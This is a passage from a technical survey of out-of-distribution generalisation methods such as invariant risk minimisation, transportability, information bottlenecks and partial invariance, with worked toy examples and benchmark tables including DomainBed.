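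Developers who have no environments, or poor ones, face a circular problem. Finding spurious correlations requires good environments, but defining good environments requires knowing which correlations are spurious (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025). The method in their paper, *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, learns which alterations of the training data to use as environments, such as rotations or changes in how closely colour follows the label. Someone still has to choose the family of alterations, so the method does not fully solve the problem.

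### Computing the new environment's probabilities

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, ask when a developer can work out P(Y given φ(X)) in the new environment from the training environments, rather than choosing among fixed invariances. They start with a *selection diagram*, a causal graph that marks which variables' mechanisms may differ between each pair of environments, including the new one. A representation φ is *transportable* if every new environment that fits the diagram and the training data has the same P(Y given φ(X)).

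Covariate shift does not guarantee this, because φ may merge inputs (see the section on marginal invariance). Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's example is a sum of binary features, such as a count of positive tests. If patients who are positive only on test A have an 80% chance of disease and those positive only on test B have a 20% chance, the chance of disease given a count of 1 can be anywhere between 20% and 80% at a new clinic, depending on its mix of the two groups. A randomly weighted sum is transportable in the same setting, because it almost certainly has a different value for each combination of features and so loses no information.

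When the diagram is known, their procedure has three steps.

1. Use the formula for φ to sort the input variables into those whose values φ fixes, those it only restricts, and those it leaves open. If φ consists of the patient's age and the count of positive tests, it fixes age and restricts the two tests.
2. Add the restriction to the diagram as a new variable.
3. Run an existing algorithm that decides whether the training distributions determine P(Y given the fixed variables and the restriction), and gives a formula if they do.

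The formula can take different parts from different environments. Consider new numbers for the two bits, with balanced classes and independent errors.

| Environment | Shape agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 75% | 90% |
| Training 2 | 60% | 10% |
| Deployment | 75% | 10% |

Suppose the diagram shows that deployment shares its shape mechanism with the first training environment and its colour mechanism with the second. For an input with shape +1 and colour −1, a positive label has weight 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 and a negative label has weight 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, so the probability of a positive label is 96%. A predictor that combines the two mechanisms in this way is 90% accurate in deployment. Predictive invariance would give only 50% accuracy, because only representations that carry no information about the label satisfy it across the two training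 environments.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim found the same ordering in a simulation with a known diagram. A predictor assembled this way had a lower loss than one built on the best invariant feature, and ERM was only slightly better than guessing. The assembled predictor also used features that do not cause the label, so their result contradicts the common advice to keep only causal features.

### When the diagram is unknown

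When no diagram is available, two assumptions replace it. The first, *causal mechanistic stability*, is that all environments share one causal graph, and that a mechanism that is the same in every training environment is also the same in deployment. For example, if a room's lights work the same way in photographs from spring and summer, they will work that way in autumn too. If they work differently in spring and summer, they may work in any way in autumn. The second assumption is a version of faithfulness: if P(Y given φ(X)) is the same in the training environments, this follows from the causal graph and is not a coincidence.

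Their duality theorem shows that, under these assumptions, φ is transportable if and only if P(Y given φ(X)) is the same in every training environment. For a two-class label, this is predictive invariance. The condition is necessary because the stability assumption allows the deployment environment to be identical to any of the training environments, so a single P(Y given φ(X)) for deployment must match all of them. It is sufficient because faithfulness implies that the equality reflects a property of the graph, and stability extends that property to deployment.

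Without the diagram, the developer in the last example no longer knows which training environment's colours to expect, and so cannot use the 90% predictor. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim illustrate this loss of information with economic data from the United States and China and a target in India. An economist would not expect India's economy to be identical to either, but the stability assumption cannot encode this knowledge.

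They also find that the IRM constraint is too weak when the loss only counts errors. With that loss, the same classifier is best in every environment as long as, for each feature value, the chance of a positive label stays on the same side of 50%. Their alternative, α-IRM, requires that for each relative weighting of misses and false alarms, the same classifier is best in every environment. This is equivalent to predictive invariance. They leave open whether α-IRM is practical with limited data.

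The theorem concerns the *probability* of the label, so it does not make predictive invariance the right choice for every structure. In the anti-causal version of the two-bit example, shape is not transportable, yet the shape rule keeps its accuracy at any class frequencies. A developer who needs only a reliable answer can therefore use shape without knowing the new clinic's disease rate, but giving each patient a reliable probability requires some information about that rate.

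## When invariance in training fails to carry over to deployment

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim had to assume that a mechanism stable across the training environments stays stable in deployment. Every method described so far needs a similar assumption, because developers can compute a penalty only on the environments they have. For example, a feature that behaves the same way in eleven training clinics may behave differently in a twelfth.

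### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out how many training environments IRM needs when the learner observes a linear mixture of features. In their model, each feature is a multiple of the label (+1 or −1) plus noise, and the multiple varies between environments only for the *environmental* features.

Invariance in training can fail to carry over to deployment when there are too few training environments. Suppose, for example, that there is one stable feature, whose multiple is always 1, and two environmental ones, brightness and contrast. The noise in each has variance 1, and the classes are balanced.

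| Environment | Multiple for brightness | Multiple for contrast | Multiple for their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Training 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Deployment | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Brightness and contrast each fail all four invariance tests, but their sum passes all four because it equals twice the label plus the same amount of noise in both training environments.

| Features used | Accuracy in each training environment | Accuracy in deployment |
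|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of brightness and contrast | 92% | 8% |
| Both | 96% | 28% |

IRM selects the predictor in the last row because it satisfies the constraint and has the lowest training risk. ERM, which here is ordinary logistic regression on the pooled data, finds the same predictor, since the two environments are mirror images and the regression gives brightness and contrast equal weight.

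A third training clinic, where the multiples are 1 for brightness and 0 for contrast, would show that the sum is not invariant. If a spurious feature weights brightness by a and contrast by b, its multiples in the three clinics are 2a, 2b and a, which are equal only if a and b are both zero.

A spurious direction that combines d environmental features has d adjustable weights, and each training environment adds one equation that those weights must satisfy. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate coincidences, the IRM constraint rules out the use of environmental features only when there are more than d training environments. In that case, every informative linear representation that satisfies the constraint ignores them. With d or fewer environments, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower risk than the ideal invariant predictor.

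In a simulation with three stable and six environmental features, invariant risk minimization (IRM) did about as well as empirical risk minimization (ERM) when there were up to six training environments, and both failed badly when the environmental features reversed. With more than six environments, IRM came close to the ideal predictor, though occasionally six were enough. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution without careful tuning of the penalty weight and learning rate.

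By this count, data from eleven clinics can rule out at most ten spurious dimensions, and photographs probably vary in more ways than that. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) call the number of environments required "prohibitively large" even for simple data models. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of scaling for class-conditional invariance, so the problem is not limited to IRM. With nonlinear features, even having enough environments gives no protection, because φ can treat unfamiliar inputs differently from training inputs.

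### Values that never occur in training

Normally distributed features can take any value in any environment, but real features have a limited range. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that this limited range makes classification harder than regression.

In a linear regression, the label equals a fixed multiple of the stable feature plus noise. Patients from a narrow range of the feature are enough to determine the multiple, which also applies outside that range. But a yes-or-no label shows only which side of a boundary a patient is on. Suppose that a score from 0 to 10 measures damage to the retina, and that every training patient scores below 3 and is healthy or scores above 7 and is diseased. Any threshold between 3 and 7 fits the training data perfectly. If the true threshold is 4 and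 every patient at the twelfth clinic scores between 4 and 5, a model with its threshold at 5 classifies them all as healthy when they are all diseased.

Ahuja and colleagues prove the general version for linear classification. If the stable features are bounded and the training environments leave a gap around the true boundary, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest achievable error in every environment, even with infinitely many training environments. The theorem rules out only the guarantee, so a threshold of 5 might still do well at most real clinics. The guarantee requires *support overlap* for the stable features, which means that training has to cover every value that occurs in deployment, as in the section on marginal invariance.

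Spurious features raise a similar problem. Suppose the shape bit always agrees with the label, while colour agrees 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. The rule "answer with the sign of shape + 0.5 × colour" makes no errors in training, because shape always outweighs colour. If deployment images have stronger colours, a positive example with colour −3 scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the rule gets it wrong.

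IRM does not reject a rule that uses colour as well as shape. Shape already determines the label, so colour adds no information, and shape and colour together satisfy predictive invariance in any number of environments. Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM both succeed, even when the rule uses colour, if the training environments cover every combination of stable and spurious values. If they cover the stable values but not the spurious ones, neither method reliably finds the robust rule.

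In the original two-bit example, shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. Colour adds information about the label there, and an invariance test can detect this because the amount varies between environments. Ahuja and colleagues think that most human-labelled image datasets are more like the version in which shape determines the label, because annotators look at the object and ignore the background.

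### The information bottleneck

Their remedy is an *information bottleneck*, which favours the lowest-entropy representation among those that predict well. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a variable is. If shape and colour are binary, shape determines the label, and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, then shape and colour together have an entropy of 1.47 bits, and shape alone has 1 bit. Both representations allow perfect accuracy, so the bottleneck selects shape alone.

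The bottleneck cannot replace invariance. In the original two-bit example, shape and colour each have 1 bit of entropy and colour predicts the label better, so a bottleneck alone would select colour. A bottleneck can also penalise the right features. If the label depends on whether two stable bits differ, a representation needs 2 bits to use them but only 1 bit to store a spurious copy of the label.

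Ahuja and colleagues therefore minimise

Σ over e of [ Rₑ(φ) + λ · (IRMv1 slope in e)² + γ · variance of φ ]

The variance is a proxy for the entropy, which is hard to compute. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so a small variance puts a low upper bound on the entropy.

They prove that, in their linear model, the bottleneck leads to the robust rule when the stable features determine the label and overlap in support. This holds with or without the invariance penalty, even if the spurious features do not overlap. In linear regression where spurious features add information, the bottleneck alone fails, but methods with the invariance constraint succeed. Their experiments mostly follow this pattern.

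| Data | ERM | Bottleneck | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, digit determines label | 60% | 72% | 61% | 72% |
| Coloured digits, a quarter of labels flipped | 17% | 50% | 67% | 68% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 50% | 56% | 55% | 54% |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 23% | 32% | 18% | 25% |

For the digits with flipped labels, the researchers followed Arjovsky and colleagues in using deployment accuracy for tuning, so the figures in that row are optimistic.

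Developers usually don't know whether their stable features determine the label, and in that case Ahuja and colleagues recommend using both penalties. The evidence for this advice is mixed. On a synthetic classification task with three training environments, using both penalties cut the error from over 40% to zero. With six environments, the error was 2% with the bottleneck alone but 43% with both penalties, no better than ERM.

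Learning only rules that use few features can guarantee low error in new environments without any environment labels. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, assume that the true rule depends on at most k of n features and that the learner considers only such rules. Given enough examples, every rule that fits them has low error in any new environment where the features used by either rule, the true or the learned, have the same joint distribution as in training, even if all other features change arbitrarily. For a fixed k, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

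Training and deployment data have to match on the features the learned rule uses, as well as those the true rule uses. Suppose the label always equals shape, and colour is −1 throughout training. A rule that copies shape when colour is −1 and reverses it when colour is +1 fits the training data perfectly but is wrong on every example with colour +1.

### Invariance and diversity

Developers can also make the training environments more varied. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, analyse how this interacts with matching. They sort features into three types:

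- An *invariant* feature has the same distribution in every training environment and every possible deployment environment.
- A *spurious invariant* feature has the same distribution in every training environment but a different one in some deployment environment.
- A *variant* feature already differs between training environments.

If all eleven clinics use the same brand of camera, its colour balance is spurious invariant, while brightness is variant.

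They assume that the invariant features determine the label, and bound the risk in a new environment by the weighted training risk plus a constant times the sum of four terms:

- ⅓ × the distance, in variant features, between the new environment and the range that the training environments span
- ⅓ × the largest distance, in variant features, between two training environments
- (B/3) × the classifier's sensitivity to spurious invariant features, where B is the largest change in their probability density between training and deployment
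- the difference between the environments' labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift

Matching the training environments can reduce the first two terms to zero. It does not reduce the third term, because spurious invariant features already match. Data augmentation can reduce the third term. For example, adding copies of the photographs with altered colour balance makes colour balance a variant feature, which matching can then remove. Adding copies with altered brightness would not reduce the term, because brightness already varied between the clinics. Careless augmentation can also increase the distance between training environments, so the two techniques work best together.

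The definitions concern each feature's own distribution and not its relation to the label, so they are less sharp than they look. Wang and colleagues illustrate a spurious invariant feature with black cats and white dogs in training, and white cats and black dogs in deployment. If cats and dogs are equally common, half the animals are black in both settings, so fur colour counts as invariant by their definition. The colour bit passed the marginal test for the same reason.

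Researchers tested the value of diversity with MixStyle, an algorithm that creates images in new styles by blending the style statistics of images from different environments. They started with three training environments and counted each blend of two as a new environment.

| Training environments | Digits | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no blending) | 62.3% | 75.1% | 61.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 77.0% | 62.0% |
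| 6 | 78.1% | 79.3% | 62.8% |

Average accuracy on unseen environments rose on all three datasets, but by less than one point on Office-Home. Wang and colleagues suspect the gain was small because the original environments in that dataset differ too little for blending to create much variety. The experiment does not separate the effect of diversity from other ways that altered images can improve training.

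### Conditions that developers cannot check

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain the weak results of invariance methods by distinguishing necessary from sufficient conditions for generalisation. They define success as finding a predictor that is optimal in every possible environment, and they assume that the training environments cover all values of the stable features.

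To be optimal in deployment, a predictor must be optimal in every training environment, and φ must keep all the information that the input contains about the stable features. Being optimal in training is sufficient if φ depends on the stable features alone, if the training environments cover every combination of stable and spurious features, or if the predictor is also optimal on every altered copy of the data that preserves the stable features.

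Nobody can verify these further conditions with few environments. Vuong and colleagues argue that a penalty aimed at one of them makes generalisation more likely but does not guarantee it, and can break a necessary condition. For example, marginal matching between clinics with different disease rates removes part of the disease signal from φ. Vuong and colleagues recommend protecting the necessary conditions first, and argue that ensembles, which combine several trained networks, help with this.

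The argument is limited by its definition of success. In the two-bit example, no predictor is optimal in every environment, because following colour is best in training and reversing that rule is best in deployment. The shape rule has the lowest worst-case error, yet it violates the first necessary condition because it is not optimal in either training environment. The argument applies best when the stable features determine the label.

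### Where the errors arise

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* provides measurements of what goes wrong. The researchers take a trained model, keep φ fixed and compute four error rates:

1. the model's error in the training environments
2. the error in the unseen environments of the best linear classifier for those environments
3. the error in the unseen environments of the best single classifier for training and unseen environments together
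4. the model's actual error in the unseen environments

Suppose these errors are 2%, 5%, 9% and 30%. Then 2 points of the final error come from underfitting. Another 3 come from φ not separating the classes well in the unseen environments, and 4 from φ putting the classes in different places there than in training. The remaining 21 come from training producing a poor classifier although a better one existed for the same features. The researchers measure invariance by testing how well a linear classifier can predict the environment from the features.

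They applied this to two datasets with equal class frequencies across environments. One was a version of the coloured digits in which each digit has its own colour, chosen at random for each environment. Colour therefore identifies the digit perfectly within an environment, but the same colour can indicate a different digit in another.

On these digits, every method, including ERM, made the training environments indistinguishable. The unseen environments usually remained easy to tell apart from the training ones, and the error there was mostly above 80%. The features still separated the classes within each environment, so nearly all the error came from misplaced classes and a badly chosen classifier. The exception was a method that uses HSIC, the kernel measure from the previous section, to penalise dependence between features and environment. At a penalty weight of about 1, it made the unseen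 environments indistinguishable from the training ones, and the error fell to 9%, the same as in training. A larger weight made the features collapse, and a weight of 0.1 left the error above 70%.

The other dataset was Camelyon-17, which has 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, each labelled for whether it contains a tumour. The researchers trained on three hospitals and kept two unseen. Here invariance did carry over, since the features were about as invariant across training and unseen hospitals as across the training hospitals alone, but the degree of invariance was not correlated with the error. For the better models, the largest part of the error came from features that did not separate the classes in the unseen hospitals. This part began to fluctuate widely only after the first few epochs, when the features had become more invariant, and this happened even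 with ERM.

The researchers then took a network that another team had pretrained on ordinary photographs, froze its features and trained only a linear classifier on top. The frozen features made the hospitals easy to tell apart.

| Training method | Error, first unseen hospital | Error, second unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network from random weights | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| ERM, frozen features | 13.8% | 7.7% |
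| ERM, frozen features, no weight decay | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| IRM, frozen features | 14.7% | 8.1% |

These results show that a model can generalise well without invariant features. They are weaker evidence that invariance harms features, because the frozen network also benefited from pretraining and a different architecture. The researchers say that the causal link between invariance and poor features is unclear.

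### When only part of the relation is stable

Sometimes no useful φ has predictive invariance. Suppose that diabetes is harder to control in some regions, so that 60-year-olds there are more likely to have retinopathy. The probability of disease given age then differs between clinics. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, look for a weaker regularity, in which the probability splits as

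Pₑ(Y = y given x) = ρ_y(x, ψₑ(x))

The function ρ is the same in every environment, so a developer can learn it from labelled training data. The function ψₑ varies, but it doesn't involve the label, so the developer can estimate it from unlabelled deployment inputs.

Their main example has two classes. X₁ is a cause of the label, here the patient's age. X₂ is an effect of the label, here a count of damaged vessels. Among patients of age x, the count averages g₁(x) for diseased patients and g₂(x) for healthy ones, and these averages are the same at every clinic. The overall average count at age x is then a mixture of the two:

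average count at x = g₁(x) · P(diseased given x) + g₂(x) · P(healthy given x)

1 = P(diseased given x) + P(healthy given x)

In matrix form, the two probabilities are multiplied by a matrix V with rows (g₁(x), g₂(x)) and (1, 1). V does not depend on the environment, and inverting it gives

P(diseased given x) = (average count at x − g₂(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₂(x))

Suppose diseased 60-year-olds average 8 damaged vessels and healthy ones average 2. If 60-year-olds at the twelfth clinic average 3.5, the probability of disease at that age is (3.5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 25%. This is the class-frequency calculation from the section on class-conditional invariance, done separately for each age.

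The method can even exploit an unstable feature, which lets a learner with unlabelled deployment data reach 90% accuracy in the two-bit example. Let shape be the stable effect and colour be x. Shape averages 0.5 among positives and −0.5 among negatives everywhere. In the unlabelled deployment data, shape averages −0.4 among examples with colour +1. The probability of a positive label given colour +1 is therefore (−0.4 + 0.5) / 1 = 10%, so the learner predicts the opposite of the colour.

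If the count of damaged vessels also depends on age and the developer leaves age out, the class averages shift with the age mix of the clinic, and V is no longer stable. The class averages also have to differ clearly. An error of 0.3 in the overall average changes the estimated probability by 5 percentage points when the class averages are 8 and 2, but by 30 when they are 3 and 2. Estimating the probabilities of three classes requires two stable effects.

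Goddard and Xiang's algorithm searches for suitable variables by minimising an estimate of the deployment risk while favouring class averages that are stable across the training environments. It outperformed the invariance methods they compared it with in simulations and on measurements from a light tunnel, a physical device that lets experimenters change one mechanism at a time. But the algorithm can confirm stability only in the training environments.

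### Averaging over environments

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, also allow the environment to affect the label directly, for example when hospitals use different diagnostic criteria. They model this effect instead of looking for features that remove it. For a yes-or-no label, their main model is

log-odds of a positive label = β · f(x) + γₑ

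f is a neural network shared by all environments. Each environment e also has a single number γₑ, which the model treats as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Training estimates f, β and σ together. For a patient at a new clinic, the model averages the predicted probability over the possible values of γ.

Suppose that the shared part gives a patient log-odds of 2 (a probability of 88%) and that σ is 1.5. At a clinic one standard deviation stricter than average, the probability is 62%, and at a clinic one standard deviation more lenient, it is 97%. The average over all clinics is about 81%. With two classes, averaging lowers the model's confidence but never changes the predicted class, which depends only on whether β · f(x) is positive. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from a better f.

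Slavutsky and Blei report that their models outperformed invariance methods on a range of tasks. They aim for low *average* risk over a population of environments, and the new environment has to come from the same population as the training ones. With eleven clinics, the estimate of σ would have a standard error of more than a fifth of its value, however many patients each clinic contributed. The model also assumes that γ is unrelated to the inputs, an assumption that fails if stricter clinics take darker photographs.

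A single γ per environment can make positive labels more or less common, but it cannot reverse the relationship between a feature and the label. In the two-bit example with balanced classes, the best γ is zero in both training environments. The model therefore reduces to ordinary logistic regression, follows colour and is right 10% of the time in deployment.

Partial invariance needs a batch of unlabelled photographs from the twelfth clinic and at least one effect of the disease that looks the same there as elsewhere. It can then adjust to that clinic, however unusual its patients are. Environment modelling needs no data from the clinic, but it predicts in the same way for every new clinic. A stricter diagnostic threshold at the twelfth clinic would break partial invariance, because the patients labelled as diseased would have more damage on average. Environment modelling can allow for this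 with a random intercept if the training clinics differ in strictness to a similar degree.

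## What experiments show about models trained for invariance

All these methods rely on conditions that a developer cannot check before deployment, so developers have to judge them by how they perform in tests. The usual test, *leave one environment out*, uses a dataset with several environments, such as the four picture styles of PACS. Researchers train on all but one environment, measure accuracy on the one they held back, repeat this for each environment, and average the results.

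### Choosing the settings

Every method has *hyperparameters*, settings fixed before training, such as the penalty weight λ. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes three ways to choose them.

1. **Training-environment validation:** set aside part of each training environment and keep the settings with the highest accuracy on those examples.
2. **Leave-one-out cross-validation:** train several times, each time without one of the training environments, and keep the settings with the highest average accuracy on the missing one.
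3. **Test-environment validation:** keep the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test environment.

A developer with no deployment data can use only the first two selection procedures, and both wrongly choose colour over shape in the two-bit example. Under either procedure, a model that uses colour averages 85% accuracy and one that uses shape only 75%, so any setting strong enough to make the model ignore colour looks worse than ERM. The third procedure picks shape, because colour fails in the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues used this third procedure to tune IRM on the coloured digits.

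Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. They accept choosing settings with data from the test environment only if researchers clearly label the results as such and limit how often they use that data.

### DomainBed

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" introduced DomainBed, a software testbed with seven image datasets and nine algorithms, to compare methods under equal conditions. Each algorithm was tested with 20 random hyperparameter settings per held-out environment, and the whole study was repeated three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for ERM and four of the invariance methods.

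| Method | Invariance | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-out cross-validation | Test-environment validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL (matches means and covariances) | Marginal | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Domain-adversarial training | Marginal | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| CDANN | Class-conditional | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| IRM | Predictive | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

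No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three procedures. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. They add that the specialised methods might gain from the same improvements.

IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from the coloured digits, where it reached 70.2% against ERM's 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 69% and ERM 71%. With training-environment validation, IRM had no advantage on the coloured digits either (51.8% against 52.0%).

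The two-bit example explains the 52%, which averages two easy tests and one that ERM fails almost completely. DomainBed's coloured digits have three environments, where colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Colour is the better feature on pooled training data only when the third environment is held out, so ERM should be right 10% of the time there and 75% of the time in each of the other two, an average of 53%.

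### Results since DomainBed

Results on these benchmarks have improved since 2020, mostly for reasons other than the classic invariance penalties. Yeom and colleagues list 2026 results on four of the datasets, using a pretrained 50-layer network and training-environment validation. ERM averages 68.9%, IRM 68.5%, domain-adversarial training 68.7% and CDANN 67.9%. CORAL reaches 70.3%, but a kernel method that also enforces marginal invariance reaches 67.7%. How a method matches the features seems to matter at least as much as which invariance it is meant to produce.

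Two of the strongest results come from quite different approaches. SWAD, which looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss, averages 72.0% without any invariance penalty. Yeom and colleagues' own method averages 73.0% and combines three things:

- a class-conditional alignment loss
- a training procedure that repeatedly holds back one training environment for practice
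- blending of examples inside the network

On the VLCS dataset, adding the method's other two parts to the alignment loss improved the result by only 1.4 points. This is some evidence for class-conditional invariance. The full method takes 45% more training time than ERM.

When class frequencies are very uneven, dealing with them directly helps more than classic matching. On the unbalanced wildlife photographs, ERM beat both adversarial methods, and it beat IRM by 2 points. A method with no invariance penalty, which first trains the features and then refits the classifier on balanced data, reached 81.6%, against 75.3% for ERM.

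### Coloured and rotated digits

Results on benchmarks such as PACS can't show which invariance is right, because nobody knows the causal structure of the data. Kaur and colleagues therefore tested CACM, an algorithm that takes the type of each shift from the user, on data whose structure they controlled. In one version of their digit images, the relation between colour and label changes between environments. In another, the angle of the digits changes but is unrelated to the label. A third combines both shifts.

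| Method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| Marginal matching | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| Class-conditional matching | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| CACM, constraint matched to the structure | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

CACM's accuracy came within five percentage points of the 75% ceiling under the colour shift. The methods all scored about the same under the rotation shift. With both shifts together, CACM was the only one of the 16 methods tested that beat chance, and only slightly. IRM's accuracy of 50.0% under the colour shift, with a standard error of 0.1, suggests that the network stopped using the image.

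Class-conditional matching is the right invariance for the colour shift, but it probably failed because it compares environments, while CACM compares images of different colours. Within a class, the share of each colour differs by only ten points between the environments, which a penalty on small batches easily misses. The colour feature differs completely between red and green images. CACM's advantage in the table therefore comes partly from the extra information in the colour labels. The earlier experiment on toy photographs isolates the effect of the constraint better, because every version there had the same attribute labels.

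Kaur and colleagues also tested models on Waterbirds, measuring accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. ERM reached 66.0%, domain-adversarial training 78.5% and CACM 84.5%. When they added weather effects that were twice as common in the test data as in the training data, accuracy fell to 37.0%, 55.5% and 70.5%. In all these experiments they chose settings using data from the test distribution, so the accuracies are higher than a developer without such data could expect.

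### The same test with different results

Coloured digits are the standard test of invariance methods, but results on them vary greatly between research groups. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) and *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang) also use this test. Every row below uses the same colour proportions as the original experiment.

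| Experiment | ERM in deployment | IRM in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 17% | 67% |
| Ahuja and colleagues | 17% | 67% |
| Kaur and colleagues | 31% | 50% |
| Behnam and Wang | 27% | 21% |
| Zheng and Teng | 28% | 15% |

IRM does far better than ERM in some experiments and clearly worse in others, depending on the network, the sample size and the tuning. A comparison in a single paper is therefore weak evidence about IRM itself.

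Behnam and Wang's own method, SaCRL, reached 45.2% accuracy on the coloured digits, which was 18 points above ERM but still below chance. Its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. They also chose SaCRL's penalty weight by its accuracy in the test environment.

SaCRL did better on three image benchmarks.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
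| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Office-Home | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

All of these models use frozen features from a small network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Behnam and Wang froze the features so that differences in accuracy would reflect only the training objective. Using a small, frozen network also makes the baselines weak, since ERM with a larger network and full training reached 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed, 21 points above SaCRL. When Behnam and Wang fine-tuned the whole network and held out the photographs of PACS for testing, SaCRL lost its lead, scoring 95.0% against 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. They argue that photographs are too easy after pretraining for the objective to matter. This is plausible, but they report no fine-tuned results for the other styles, where SaCRL gained most with frozen features.

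Another experiment with SaCRL suggests that some of its gain over ERM does not come from finding the right invariance. In the simulation where input and label cause each other equally strongly, none of the three invariances holds, yet SaCRL reached 73.9% and ERM 61.2%. SaCRL also trains on the worst half of the environments and keeps the best of several random starts, and either could help regardless of the causal structure.

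### Why ordinary training does well

One explanation for ERM's success is that the benchmarks do not test robustness to spurious features. On many of them, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the unseen one, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this happens because the spurious features in those datasets do not change in a harmful way.

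In the two-bit example, ERM follows colour, so its accuracy in deployment equals the rate at which colour agrees with the label there. If that rate falls from 85% to 78%, ERM still beats the shape rule by three points. The shape rule does better on a benchmark only if the rate falls below 75%. ERM's good results on a benchmark with milder shifts would therefore not predict its accuracy after a large one.

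Averages can also hide harmful shifts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called OODSelect to find coherent subsets of the test data in widely used benchmarks where accuracy on the line does not hold. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in four fifths of the deployment data and 10% of the time in the rest. The colour rule is then right 74% of the time overall, almost the same as shape, but it is wrong on 90% of the examples in the last fifth.

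ERM has no such advantage on benchmarks chosen for their harmful spurious features. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports a method that used a little unlabelled target data and beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 points on CelebA, a dataset of faces. Marginal matching did not produce these gains. Most of the older adaptation methods generalised poorly, and some scored below ERM.

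Zheng and Teng instead attribute ERM's good performance to large differences between the training environments. They start from a regression where one variable causes Y and another is a copy of Y plus noise. If the noise in Y has variance 1 and the noise in the copy has variances 1, 2 and 3 across three environments, ERM gives the copy a weight of 1/3. With thirty environments and variances from 1 to 30, the weight falls to about 0.06, so the model relies almost entirely on the cause.

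The same pattern appears on coloured digits. ERM's deployment accuracy was 28.3% when colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Accuracy rose to 49.5% when agreement in the second environment was lowered to 50%.

However, both changes also weakened the spurious feature on average, and ERM depends only on the pooled data. In the regression, thirty environments that all had variance 15.5 would give the copy the same 6%, even though its noise would not differ between them. In the coloured digits, colour's average agreement fell from 85% to 70%, which is below shape's 75%. Two identical environments with 70% agreement would give the same pooled data. Zheng and Teng's general theorem cannot settle the matter, because it gives a small error bound for any estimator, including one that ignores the data.

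*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results that fit the pooled-average account. Adding a third training environment where colour agreed with the label 70% of the time, which made the average 80%, did not prevent failure when the relationship reversed. Adding one where colour agreed with the label 20% of the time, which made the average 63%, brought worst-case accuracy much closer to typical accuracy.

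IRM needs differences between training environments to detect that colour is unreliable. In Zheng and Teng's experiment, IRM was 13 points worse than ERM when the environments were similar and 8 points better when they differed more (57.4% against 49.5%). More varied training data helped both methods, but for different reasons.

Penalties may also make a model worse at its basic task. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) attributes the weak results of many methods to the extra training error that a penalty causes, and proposes reducing the penalty only among solutions that are already optimal for ERM. This avoids unnecessary training error, but it cannot recover the robust shape rule in the two-bit example, because that rule has 10 points more training error than the colour rule.

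### Large pretrained models

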